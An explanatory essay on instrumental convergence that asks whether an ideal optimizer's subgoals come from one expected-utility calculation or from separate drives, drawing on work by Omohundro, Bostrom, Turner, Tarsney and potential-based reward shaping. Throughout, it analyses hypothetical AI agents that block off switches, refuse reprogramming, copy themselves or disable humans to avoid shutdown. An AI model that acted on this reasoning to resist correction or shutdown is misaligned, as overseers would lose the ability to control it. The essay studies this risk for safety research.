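# One calculation or several drives: what the behaviour of an ideal optimizer can and cannot show

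## Convergent subgoals, drives and ideal optimizers

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A convergent subgoal is something useful for a wide range of final goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources or gathering information. For example, a machine whose final goal is to win chess games and one whose final goal is to make paperclips will both do better with more electricity, and neither will achieve anything once it is switched off. Instrumental convergence is the claim that capable agents will therefore pursue many of the same subgoals. Most of the writing on it concerns the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the claim would let people predict something about a machine's behaviour while knowing very little about its goals.

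It is less clear whether these subgoals are separate tendencies. A machine that guards its power supply, collects money and studies its surroundings may have three tendencies, or one that takes three forms. Whether anyone could tell which by watching the machine may depend on how close it comes to perfect rationality.

### The lists of Omohundro and Bostrom

Most later lists of convergent subgoals derive from one by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system of any design will have drives to model its own operation and to improve itself. He argued that it will also express its goals as a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and try to approximate economic rationality. On his account, it will protect that function from modification and its measurement of utility from corruption. It will also protect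 itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The goal does not include survival or computers, but the robot can't play chess if somebody turns it off. Shutdown therefore scores very badly by the robot's own measure, and the robot will act to prevent it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, he added that the robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, and that the same pressures apply whether engineers build the system from neural networks or from theorem provers.

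The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in its usual general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that achieving certain subgoals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five categories of these subgoals, which partly overlap with Omohundro's drives.

| Bostrom's category | Why it helps | Nearest drive in Omohundro's list |
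|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still act for its goal | Self-protection |
| Goal-content integrity | A later self with different goals would work for different ends | Protecting the utility function |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions | Self-improvement and rationality |
| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more valued output from the same inputs | Efficient use of resources |
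| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal | Acquiring resources |

Writers group these tendencies differently. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sorted them into four groups and put protecting the utility function under self-protection, since he regards that function as the system's most precious part. Bostrom separates self-preservation from goal-content integrity and thinks the latter is in a sense more fundamental. Software can copy itself and switch bodies, so the survival of one particular copy may matter little to it if something with the same goals carries on. The length of a list is therefore weak evidence of how many separate tendencies an agent has.

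Bostrom also attaches conditions to every item. Knowledge takes time and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock. It then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

Agents also do not necessarily pursue everything that would help them achieve their goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that some things would help with most goals from the claim that most agents will pursue them, and thinks the second is much harder to establish. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The question of whether there is one tendency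 or several arises only for agents that pursue convergent subgoals to some degree.

### What a drive is

Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." This definition covers both a part of how an agent thinks and a pattern in its choices. For example, a chess player may castle early in nearly every game because she learned from a teacher, as a rule of thumb, that an exposed king is dangerous. That rule is part of how she thinks, and a better teacher might have left it out. Or she may have no such rule, but work out each position afresh and find that castling early is usually best. Her tendency is then a pattern in her choices, and no part of her thinking is devoted to castling. In both cases, the tendency is present unless something counteracts it.

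Omohundro's explanations support both readings. In the 2013 text he likens the drives to those of humans and animals, which suggests that they are parts of the system, but he also derives them from the maximization of expected utility, which suggests that they are a pattern in its behaviour. An article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, describes the drives as economic, in the sense that a system does not have to obey them but will be worse off if it doesn't. That loss follows from the system's goal and circumstances, and it would exist even if nothing inside the system corresponded to the drive.

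One example in the 2008 talk also fits the second reading better. Suppose engineers try to stop a system from improving itself by giving it a kind of revulsion at changing its own code. Omohundro expects the system to treat the revulsion as another obstacle and perhaps to build a proxy to do the improved computing for it. If the drive to self-improve came from a separate component, an opposing component of equal strength ought to cancel it. In his example the drive comes from the system's goal, so the system looks for another way to get the benefits of self-improvement.

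Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for a related reason. He thinks it suggests a psychological tug that willpower may sometimes resist, and nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves most people's goals. Describing the disagreement between the two accounts of convergent subgoals requires a narrower sense of the word than Omohundro's. Here a drive is a standing tendency toward one kind of thing, whose strength the agent does not recompute from its final goal at each choice. The player who follows the rule of thumb has a drive to castle in this sense, while the player who calculates shows the same pattern without having the drive.

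### The unified and the plural account

The unified account treats all the convergent subgoals as expressions of one tendency, which its proponents usually call power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains how the listed subgoals fit this description. An agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it exists and none afterwards. Resources, information and better cognition all increase what it can achieve. He thinks one could argue that every plausible convergent subgoal either is a form of power or contributes to it, but his own results do not depend on that claim.

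On the plural account, the convergent subgoals are separate drives that can vary independently. The account is appealing partly because it seems to fit living things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that instrumental convergence scenarios tend to assume a unitary optimizer, whose single overriding goal determines all its instrumental goals, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function.

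The accounts differ over what happens when something changes inside the agent. Suppose an engineer alters the chess robot so that it no longer resists shutdown. If the plural account is true of the robot, this change can leave its other subgoals alone, so that it lets people unplug it but goes on collecting money and computers exactly as before. In general, one subgoal can grow stronger, weaken or disappear while the others stay the same. If the unified account is true, the subgoals have a common source, so the engineer has no separate self-protection to remove and must change that source. She might make the robot care only about the game now on the board. It would then have no reason to resist shutdown after that game, but it would also have no reason to save money for chess tutors or to improve its program for next year.

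Subgoals can change together without changing by equal amounts in all circumstances. A robot that already has more money than it can use will stop collecting it but may guard its plug as carefully as ever. The unified account is consistent with this, because more money would no longer add to what the robot can achieve. The accounts differ only over changes that leave the agent's final goal, beliefs and situation unchanged.

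A different kind of independence is easy to confuse with this one. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked which choices an agent would be likely to make if nobody knew what it desired. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he found a bias toward preserving one's desires and toward choices that leave more choices open later, but no bias toward survival. Some subgoals on the usual lists may therefore be better supported than others. But Gallow's result concerns what agents with many different sets of desires would be likely to choose, while the plural account concerns the make-up of a single agent. Either account could be true of an agent whether it had every subgoal on the list or only two.

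### Expected utility, policies and values

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the action. Suppose the chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it can enter one of two tournaments. It is certain to win 10 games in the small one and has an even chance of winning 30 games or none in the large one. The large tournament has an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so a robot that maximizes expected utility enters it. As Tarsney points out, the assumption that an agent maximizes expected utility concerns how it pursues its goals and places no restriction on what the goals are.

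Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, usually uses a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so later rewards usually count for less. The agent's utility is the sum of these discounted rewards.

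A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation. If the robot's battery can only be charged or empty, "play when charged, recharge when empty" is a complete policy.

A value function gives the expected total future reward from each state, given how the agent will act from there. Suppose five hours of the tournament remain, the robot wins one game an hour, a recharge takes two hours, and later wins count as much as earlier ones. With a full battery, which lasts to the end, the robot's state has a value of 5. With an empty battery the value is 3, and after a permanent shutdown it is 0. The wins have terminal value because the utility function rewards them for their own sake. The battery's charge has only instrumental value, equal to the number of expected wins it adds, which is 2 here. In symbols, the value of state s under policy π is V^π(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ)], where R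 is the reward, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ sets how much later rewards count (here, γ = 1). The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s.

An ideal optimizer has unlimited computation and memory, and always takes an action with the highest expected utility. In chess, it would follow every line of play to the end of the game before making its first move. Actual chess programs look some distance ahead and then estimate how good the position is. They are bounded agents, which means they fall short of the ideal because their planning, memory, knowledge or training is limited. An ideal optimizer can still be unlucky, since it would enter the large tournament and might have no wins.

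*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses value functions to define power exactly. The power of a state is, roughly, its optimal value averaged over a range of reward functions. The definition leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot control, and rescales the result. Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open in this sense.

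The average is taken over many possible goals, but each optimal agent maximizes only its own. Saying that such agents seek power therefore describes what they tend to do, and power need not appear anywhere in their calculations. Power also cannot always be measured on a single scale. Tarsney shows that without substantive information about an agent's final goals, nobody can rank all of its options by how much power they give.

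### Observational equivalence

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations of a given kind, so the kind has to be specified. For example, one chess program might calculate every move while another looks up the same moves in an enormous table. The hypotheses "it calculates" and "it uses a table" are equivalent for someone who sees only the games, but not for someone who can measure how much memory each program uses. They are also not equivalent for someone who can delete one row of the table, because the program that uses it would then go wrong only in that position.

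Behaviour here means what an agent does in every situation it could face, including those it never meets, which is the same as its policy. Its inner workings include its code, memory and internal activity, and the effects of altering any of them. The engineer who alters the chess robot is therefore doing more than observing its behaviour. The unified and plural accounts can agree about every action of the unaltered robot and still disagree about what her alteration would do.

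The standard argument for treating agents as maximizers of expected utility also concerns only behaviour. Omohundro appeals to a theorem from economics that an agent must act *as if* it maximizes expected utility or else be open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. The theorem does not show what goes on inside an agent that avoids such losses.

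Even the "as if" claim is empty until someone specifies the goal. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh note in *AI prediction case study 5* that any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function, though it may be a complicated or obscure one. Anyone free to choose the utility function could therefore explain a robot's resistance to shutdown by adding survival to the things it values for their own sake. A fair comparison of the two accounts has to hold the final goal constant.

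The thesis to examine is that the unified and plural accounts predict the same behaviour for an ideal optimizer with a fixed final goal. If so, nothing such an agent could do in any situation would show whether it has one tendency or several drives. Behavioural evidence on the question could then come only from bounded agents, including those that learn or rely on rules of thumb.

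## How one calculation produces every convergent subgoal

An agent that calculates expected utility can guard its power supply, study its surroundings and resist shutdown without valuing any of these things. It only has to predict the results of each available action and compare how well they serve its final goal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described this basic calculation in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007).

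### A decision system with four parts

Yudkowsky's system consists of a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. In his example, somebody's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death has a utility of 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living if she gets penicillin and a 0.3 chance if she doesn't. These probabilities are therefore also the expected utilities of the two actions, so the system gives her the penicillin.

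No part of this system records that penicillin is valuable. Yudkowsky remarks that instrumental values have "vanished entirely", because actions lead directly to outcomes. An observer would call the difference of 0.6 between the two actions the value of penicillin, and that difference depends on the system's beliefs. If the system came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would withhold the drug, even though its utilities had not changed.

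Instrumental values become useful again when a planner has limited computation. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so no real planner can compare them all. But someone who wants chocolate may notice that getting into the car usually leads to reaching the supermarket. She can then temporarily value getting into the car and look for ways to do it. Yudkowsky regards this kind of value purely as an aid to computation, which a planner should discard wherever the regularity breaks down. For example, she would not rip off the car's door with a steam shovel to get in, and she would have no reason to get in if an earthquake had destroyed the supermarket's chocolate.

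Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) models an ideal optimizer as an agent that chooses every action to maximize the discounted sum of its future utility. Hibbard concludes that such an agent has no drives or goals except those its utility function expresses, so he replaces Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and Bostrom's "instrumental goals" with the term "unintended instrumental actions". The agent would keep secrets, mislead people or add to its computing power only if doing so raised its expected utility. Hibbard thinks it especially important not to imagine drives that could conflict with the utility function. He admits that this basic framework is inadequate for some of these actions, since it assumes that the agent cannot die and that its utility function never changes. He develops more flexible versions later in the book.

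Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *Instrumental convergence*. Nobody can board a plane without a ticket, but passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect a ticket to get them there, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. A person with such a drive would buy tickets without checking whether she wanted to travel. Likewise, a strong chess program can guard its pawns without having a drive to protect them, and it will sacrifice a pawn whenever that gives it the best chance of checkmate. An extra drive could even get in the way, since a machine that made paperclips but also valued resources for their own sake might hold on to its metal instead of using it.

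These arguments show that an agent can pursue convergent subgoals without separate drives, but they don't rule out agents that have such drives. Yudkowsky himself counts human curiosity as a separate drive that evolved, and engineers can give a machine extra rewards, called shaping rewards, for reaching useful states.

### A robot with a parcel

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel and nothing otherwise. To succeed, it must still be switched on, have enough charge and pick the right route. The probabilities of these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and they are independent, so its expected reward is

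10 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.0

Before setting off, the robot could block its off switch, which would make it certain to stay on. The expected reward would then be 10 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, a gain of 0.5. Charging the battery instead would raise the second probability to 0.9 and the expected reward to 3.6. Reading a map instead would make the right route certain and raise the expected reward to 4.0.

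| Action | Probability it changes | Gain at the start | Gain once the route is known | Gain if the parcel is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing switch-off | Staying on: 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Charging | Enough charge: 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Reading a map | Right route: 0.5 to 1 | 2.0 | None left | 0 |

This robot uses one formula, which rewards only delivery, though someone watching it might see self-preservation, resource acquisition and a desire for knowledge. If it has time for just one of the three actions, it reads the map.

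The gains also depend on one another. Reading the map doubles the other two gains, because a robot that is on and charged is then twice as likely to arrive. Measured separately at the start, the three gains add up to 4.1, but taking all three actions raises the expected reward by 7.0, from 2.0 to 9.0. No fixed number for each subgoal could match these gains in every situation. If the customer cancels the order and the parcel becomes worthless, all three gains fall to zero at once without the robot having to unlearn anything.

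The same calculation also leads the robot to protect its goal. Suppose a technician offers to reprogram the robot to count passing cars, and it would then never deliver the parcel. The robot's present goal rewards deliveries, and accepting would reduce their expected number, so refusing is worth the whole 2.0. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this subgoal, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. This is an objection to the claim that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals, but it does not change the robot's calculation, because an ideal optimizer evaluates the offer with the utility function it has when it chooses.

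### Power as a single drive

Saying that the robot has a single drive toward power, which it satisfies by staying on, charging and learning the route, is as redundant as saying that it has three separate drives. If "power" means the ability to achieve the robot's own goal, then the robot's power is its expected reward, which it was already maximizing and which is 2.0 at the start and 4.0 after it reads the map. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that power in this sense is useful by definition, so the claim that agents would benefit from it is easy to establish but uninteresting. He writes that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense.

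Tarsney instead defines power without mentioning the agent's goal, by comparing the sets of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that different situations make available. This explains why survival and information help with so many goals. An agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, and an agent that reads a map can still ignore it. With some idealization, neither loses any lottery it could have had otherwise, and adding lotteries to a set never makes the best available one worse.

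Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, however, and then the final goal matters. Tarsney's proof that power gives no complete ranking uses a choice of this kind. In a version with four possible outcomes, the agent has two options:

- Option A lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely.
- Option B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each.

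An agent satisfied with every outcome except one prefers option A, which gives it an expected utility of 1, to option B, which gives it 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers B, which gives it 1/2, to A, which gives it 1/3. A drive toward power could not guide either agent's choice unless it took the final goal into account, and expected utility already does that. Tarsney thinks power is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of controlling nearly everything, since almost any goal would favour that position. But an agent maximizing expected utility would favour it without a separate drive.

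A drive toward power can also lead an agent to choose badly. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner describes a small environment with randomly drawn rewards. Going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, but north has only a 1/3 chance of being optimal and north-east has a 2/3 chance. An agent that always sought more power would go north, which is the wrong choice for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average of how well an agent could do, while the chance of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best.

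Limited agents can still benefit from something like a power drive. In 1980 Hibbard wrote a program for the board game Othello that scored positions by adding up several features and learned how to weight them. The program improved greatly when he added a feature for the number of moves open to it minus the number open to its opponent, and afterwards nobody in his department could beat it. A player that could follow every line to the end of the game would not need that feature.

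### What is true of most goals

"Tend" in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* refers to a count of goals, not to a tendency inside each agent. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if it is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the other is.

For example, suppose a robot can switch itself off forever or settle permanently in either of two rooms, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in any of six possible orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of these orders and a room does in the other four, so staying on is optimal for four of the six reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind for environments in which the options after one action include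 a relabelled copy of the options after another. They apply one of these results to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

The two robots that do best by shutting down do so at once, without having to overcome an urge to live. The other four stay on because they get more reward in a room than from shutting down. The theorem would be equally true of them if they had no internal parts devoted to survival or power.

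Thorstad adds that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from facts about most rearrangements of its values. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. The agents are built the same way in both cases, and only the environment has changed.

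The theorems cover optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the approach to other ways of making decisions, including random choice and choices based on learning. In 2023 Turner added a note to an earlier post about the original work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He wrote that the post's narrow technical claims are correct but that it is practically irrelevant to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because it gives a very unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning. This seriously limits the theorems' use for predicting how trained systems behave, but they still hold for ideal optimizers.

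### Whether a survival drive must be built in

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador took an opposing view in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that natural selection built a survival instinct into animals' nervous systems, but that AI systems did not evolve, so their intelligence is separate from any urge to survive and can serve whatever goals people give them. This implies that a machine will not fight for its existence unless someone builds in a drive to do so.

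In an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a simple Markov decision process in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot a survival instinct. In the parcel example, blocking the off switch is worth 0.5 for the same reason.

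LeCun answered that the robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee, and people could then turn it off. He was right about a robot with this goal, and the calculation gives the same result, because the robot gets no further reward for staying on after the delivery. LeCun said he understood Russell's argument but thought it relevant only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He therefore disagreed with Russell mainly about what engineers would build. Russell was right that self-preservation can arise without a built-in drive.

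LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. As evidence, he cited the absence of domination behaviour in non-social animals such as orangutans. His claim may be true of animals, whose drives evolved, but it is false of an ideal optimizer. The parcel robot, for example, would choose charging, which is worth 1.6, over an immediate reward of 1.

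Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses a test in which researchers gave a chatbot an email saying it was about to be shut down because the company no longer wanted to pursue the chatbot's goal. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded from chatbots' behaviour in such tests that these systems "want to survive like we do." When the writer asked him whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize that it needs to survive. This is essentially Russell's argument, and it gives a reason to expect self-preservation without an instinct, so it doesn't support the comparison with human wants.

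### Useful subgoals and pursued subgoals

Zador also doubted that attacking humans would be the coffee robot's optimal solution, because they may retaliate. Russell replied that it was optimal in the problem as he had defined it. Both points are sound, because whether an agent pursues something useful depends on the drawbacks of pursuing it and on the agent's other options.

Thorstad illustrates this distinction with the bank robbery, and Gallow makes the same point about wealth. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Yudkowsky's example is a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco. It would get the buyer there, but so would a $400 ticket.

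Suppose the parcel robot incurs a penalty of 0.6 for blocking its off switch. A robot that cannot get a map will leave the switch alone, because blocking it gains only 0.5 before the penalty. A robot that has read the map will block it, because the gain is now 1.0. Staying on is useful to both robots, and neither has a stronger survival drive than the other. An ideal optimizer that lets people turn it off may therefore be making the same calculation as one that resists.

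Gallow's results use a weak sense of "convergent". An act qualifies if an agent with randomly selected desires has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. Such an act can still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and one billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. In this sense, he finds biases toward acts that leave less to chance, preserve desires, and allow more choices later.

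An act that leads to more choices later can also carry a greater risk of death. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option in the first round, because playing can lead to many more choices. Survival and having more choices, which people often group together under "power", therefore favour different acts. An ideal optimizer can compare the expected utility of playing with that of stopping, so it does not need a separate rule about which takes priority.

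## How a set of drives can reproduce the same choices

One calculation can look like several drives from the outside, and an agent built from several drives can make exactly the same choices as an ideal optimizer. Reinforcement learning offers two ways to build such an agent. One divides the final reward among several modules, and the other adds rewards for reaching useful states.

### Dividing the reward among modules

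*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of simpler subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected total future reward from taking that action and then following some policy. The subagents pass their Q-values to a central arbitrator, which adds them up for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

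Suppose a robot delivers both parcels and letters, and one module counts only the parcels while another counts only the letters. Driving north has a Q-value of 20 for the parcel module and 4 for the letter module. Driving south has Q-values of 12 and 15. The arbitrator adds the values for each direction and sends the robot south, because 27 is more than 24. If each module had reported only its highest-valued direction, the arbitrator would have had one vote for each and no way to compare the parcel module's loss from going south (8) with the letter module's loss from going north (11).

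Whether the agent ends up with the best overall policy depends on how the modules' Q-values account for later choices. Russell and Zimdars found that it does if every module learns by the Sarsa method, but that it can fall short if every module uses Q-learning. Sarsa evaluates the policy that the agent actually follows, while Q-learning evaluates each action as if the next one would be the action with the learner's own highest Q-value. That assumption is harmless for a learner that controls the whole agent, but a single module doesn't control the agent's next action.

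Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) explain the failure with a small example in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can complete goal 1, complete goal 2 or wait, and the task ends as soon as it completes either goal. Let goal 1 be worth 10 and goal 2 be worth 8, with a discount rate γ of 0.9. The best policy is to complete goal 1 at once. But if each module evaluates waiting as if it alone will make the next choice, the first gives waiting a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the second gives it 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The sum is 16.2, which is more than the 10 for completing goal 1, so the agent waits. It then faces the same choice again, and so it waits forever.

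The sum is too high because it counts both goals, although the agent can complete only one. In general, adding up each module's best outcome gives at least as much as the best outcome for all of them together:

Σᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Laroche and colleagues compare the stuck agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it is equally hungry and thirsty and cannot decide whether to eat or drink. Unlike the donkey, the agent gets stuck even when one goal is clearly better, and making it choose partly at random would not help.

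They observed the same thing in a maze game called Pac-Boy, in which the player earns 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 when a ghost touches it. They assigned a module to each place where a fruit could be. When every module assumed control of later moves and γ was 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came too close. Lowering γ to 0.4 cured this, because delay then costs more. (In the example with two goals, waiting would be worth only 0.4 × 18 = 7.2.)

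*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes a similar error, called the "illusion of control", in an agent that combines the preferences of several moral theories. In one test, the agent can lie to a guard and then push a large man to save other people. A theory that favours the rescue values the lie as though the push will follow, while a theory that forbids pushing values it as though the push won't. With values learned this way, the agent often lied and then didn't push the man, so the lie achieved nothing.

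The error disappears if every module evaluates the policy that they jointly follow. In the example with two goals, suppose the joint policy is to complete goal 1. The first module still gives waiting a value of 9, but the second now gives it 0, because the agent will never complete goal 2. Waiting is worth 9 in total and completing goal 1 is worth 10, so the agent completes goal 1.

Laroche and colleagues prove that this works in general. Let π(s′) be the action that the whole agent will take in the next state s′. The Q-value of module i then satisfies

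Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, π(s′))]

All the modules refer to the same next action, so their equations add up to a single equation for the total reward R and the total value Q:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γQ(s′, π(s′))]

The arbitrator always picks the action with the highest total, so Q(s′, π(s′)) equals the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′. Substituting this gives the Bellman optimality equation, Q(s, a) = E[R + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]. When γ is below 1, the equation's only solution is Q\*, the Q-values of an ideal optimizer. The agent therefore chooses as well as an ideal optimizer would.

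The proof requires each module to have access to the full state. It did not apply to Pac-Boy, where each module had information only about the player's position and its own fruit. Modules that estimated the joint policy still came close to the best possible play with γ at 0.9.

This construction only partly supports the plural account, because its modules divide up the final goal. The parcel module and the letter module would both give a charged battery a high value, but neither is devoted to charging. A module devoted only to charging would have no share of the final reward. To get separate drives toward survival, resources and information, an engineer has to reward the robot for things its final goal does not reward.

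### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards of this kind can easily distort behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of a robot footballer with an extra reward for getting the ball, which may touch the ball repeatedly without ever trying to score. In both cases, the agent can return to where it began with a net gain in reward.

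Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping reward that rules out such profits. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, which has no discounting, each move toward the goal earns an extra 3 and each move away loses 3, so a full circle earns nothing extra.

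With discounting, the extra rewards along a path of T steps add up as follows:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a path runs through states with potentials of 0, 4 and 10. The first step earns 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6. The second earns 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so the total is 8.1. If the middle state had a potential of 7 instead, the two steps would contribute 6.3 and 1.8, and the total would still be 8.1.

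*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one place to another depends only on the two places, not the route. If the task never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, so the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. In a task that ends and has no discounting, the designer can get the same result by giving the final state a potential of zero.

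Klassen's slides set out the proof that the agent's best choices stay the same in every state. It starts from the Bellman optimality equation for the original task. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman optimality equation for the task with the extra reward, so the new Q-values are Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Klassen notes that the same shift occurs for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of optimal.

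Potentials can also be added. Suppose an engineer gives a robot three extra rewards, one based on its charge, one on how safe it is from being switched off, and one on how much it knows about the route. If each has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), their sum has that form too, with a potential equal to the sum of the three. An ideal planner therefore behaves exactly the same with these rewards as without them, however large they are. If securing the off switch raises the safety potential by 1,000, the robot receives 1,000 then and loses it again by the end of the task. An observer could never discover the extra rewards from this robot's behaviour, although they can make a large difference to a robot that is still learning.

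Some models of animal motivation come close to this form. In the models in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an animal has set points for its internal condition, a drive measures how far it is from them, and reward is proportional to the drop in the drive from one step to the next. If Φ is minus the drive, this is exactly a potential-based reward when γ is 1. When γ is below 1, the reward has an extra term, −(1 − γ) times the drive after the step. This term is a small penalty for each step that ends away from the set points, and it can change which policy is best.

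### In what sense the condition is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the rewards may make the agent's policy suboptimal if it is neither potential-based nor a multiplication of all rewards by a positive number. In Parr's formulation, each such shaping reward changes the optimal policy in some Markov decision process, though not necessarily in all of them.

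The parcel robot earns 10 for a delivery. When it has time for only one preparation, it reads the map, which is worth 2.0, rather than charging, which is worth 1.6. A fixed bonus of 0.1 for charging is not potential-based, but it leaves the map as the best choice. A bonus of 0.5 makes the robot charge instead. The bonus of 0.1 would also lead to the wrong choice in a building where reading the map was worth less than 0.1 more than charging.

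The original proof assumed that the designer knew nothing about which moves were possible, so it had to allow for environments in which an agent could jump between distant states. Jenner and colleagues proved the same result under a weaker assumption, which lets the designer know that many moves are impossible, as in a grid where an agent can only step to a neighbouring square. As long as the agent might be able to choose between any two states that could come next, only potential-based rewards are guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged. The result therefore covers many realistic cases in which a designer knows the general layout but not the details.

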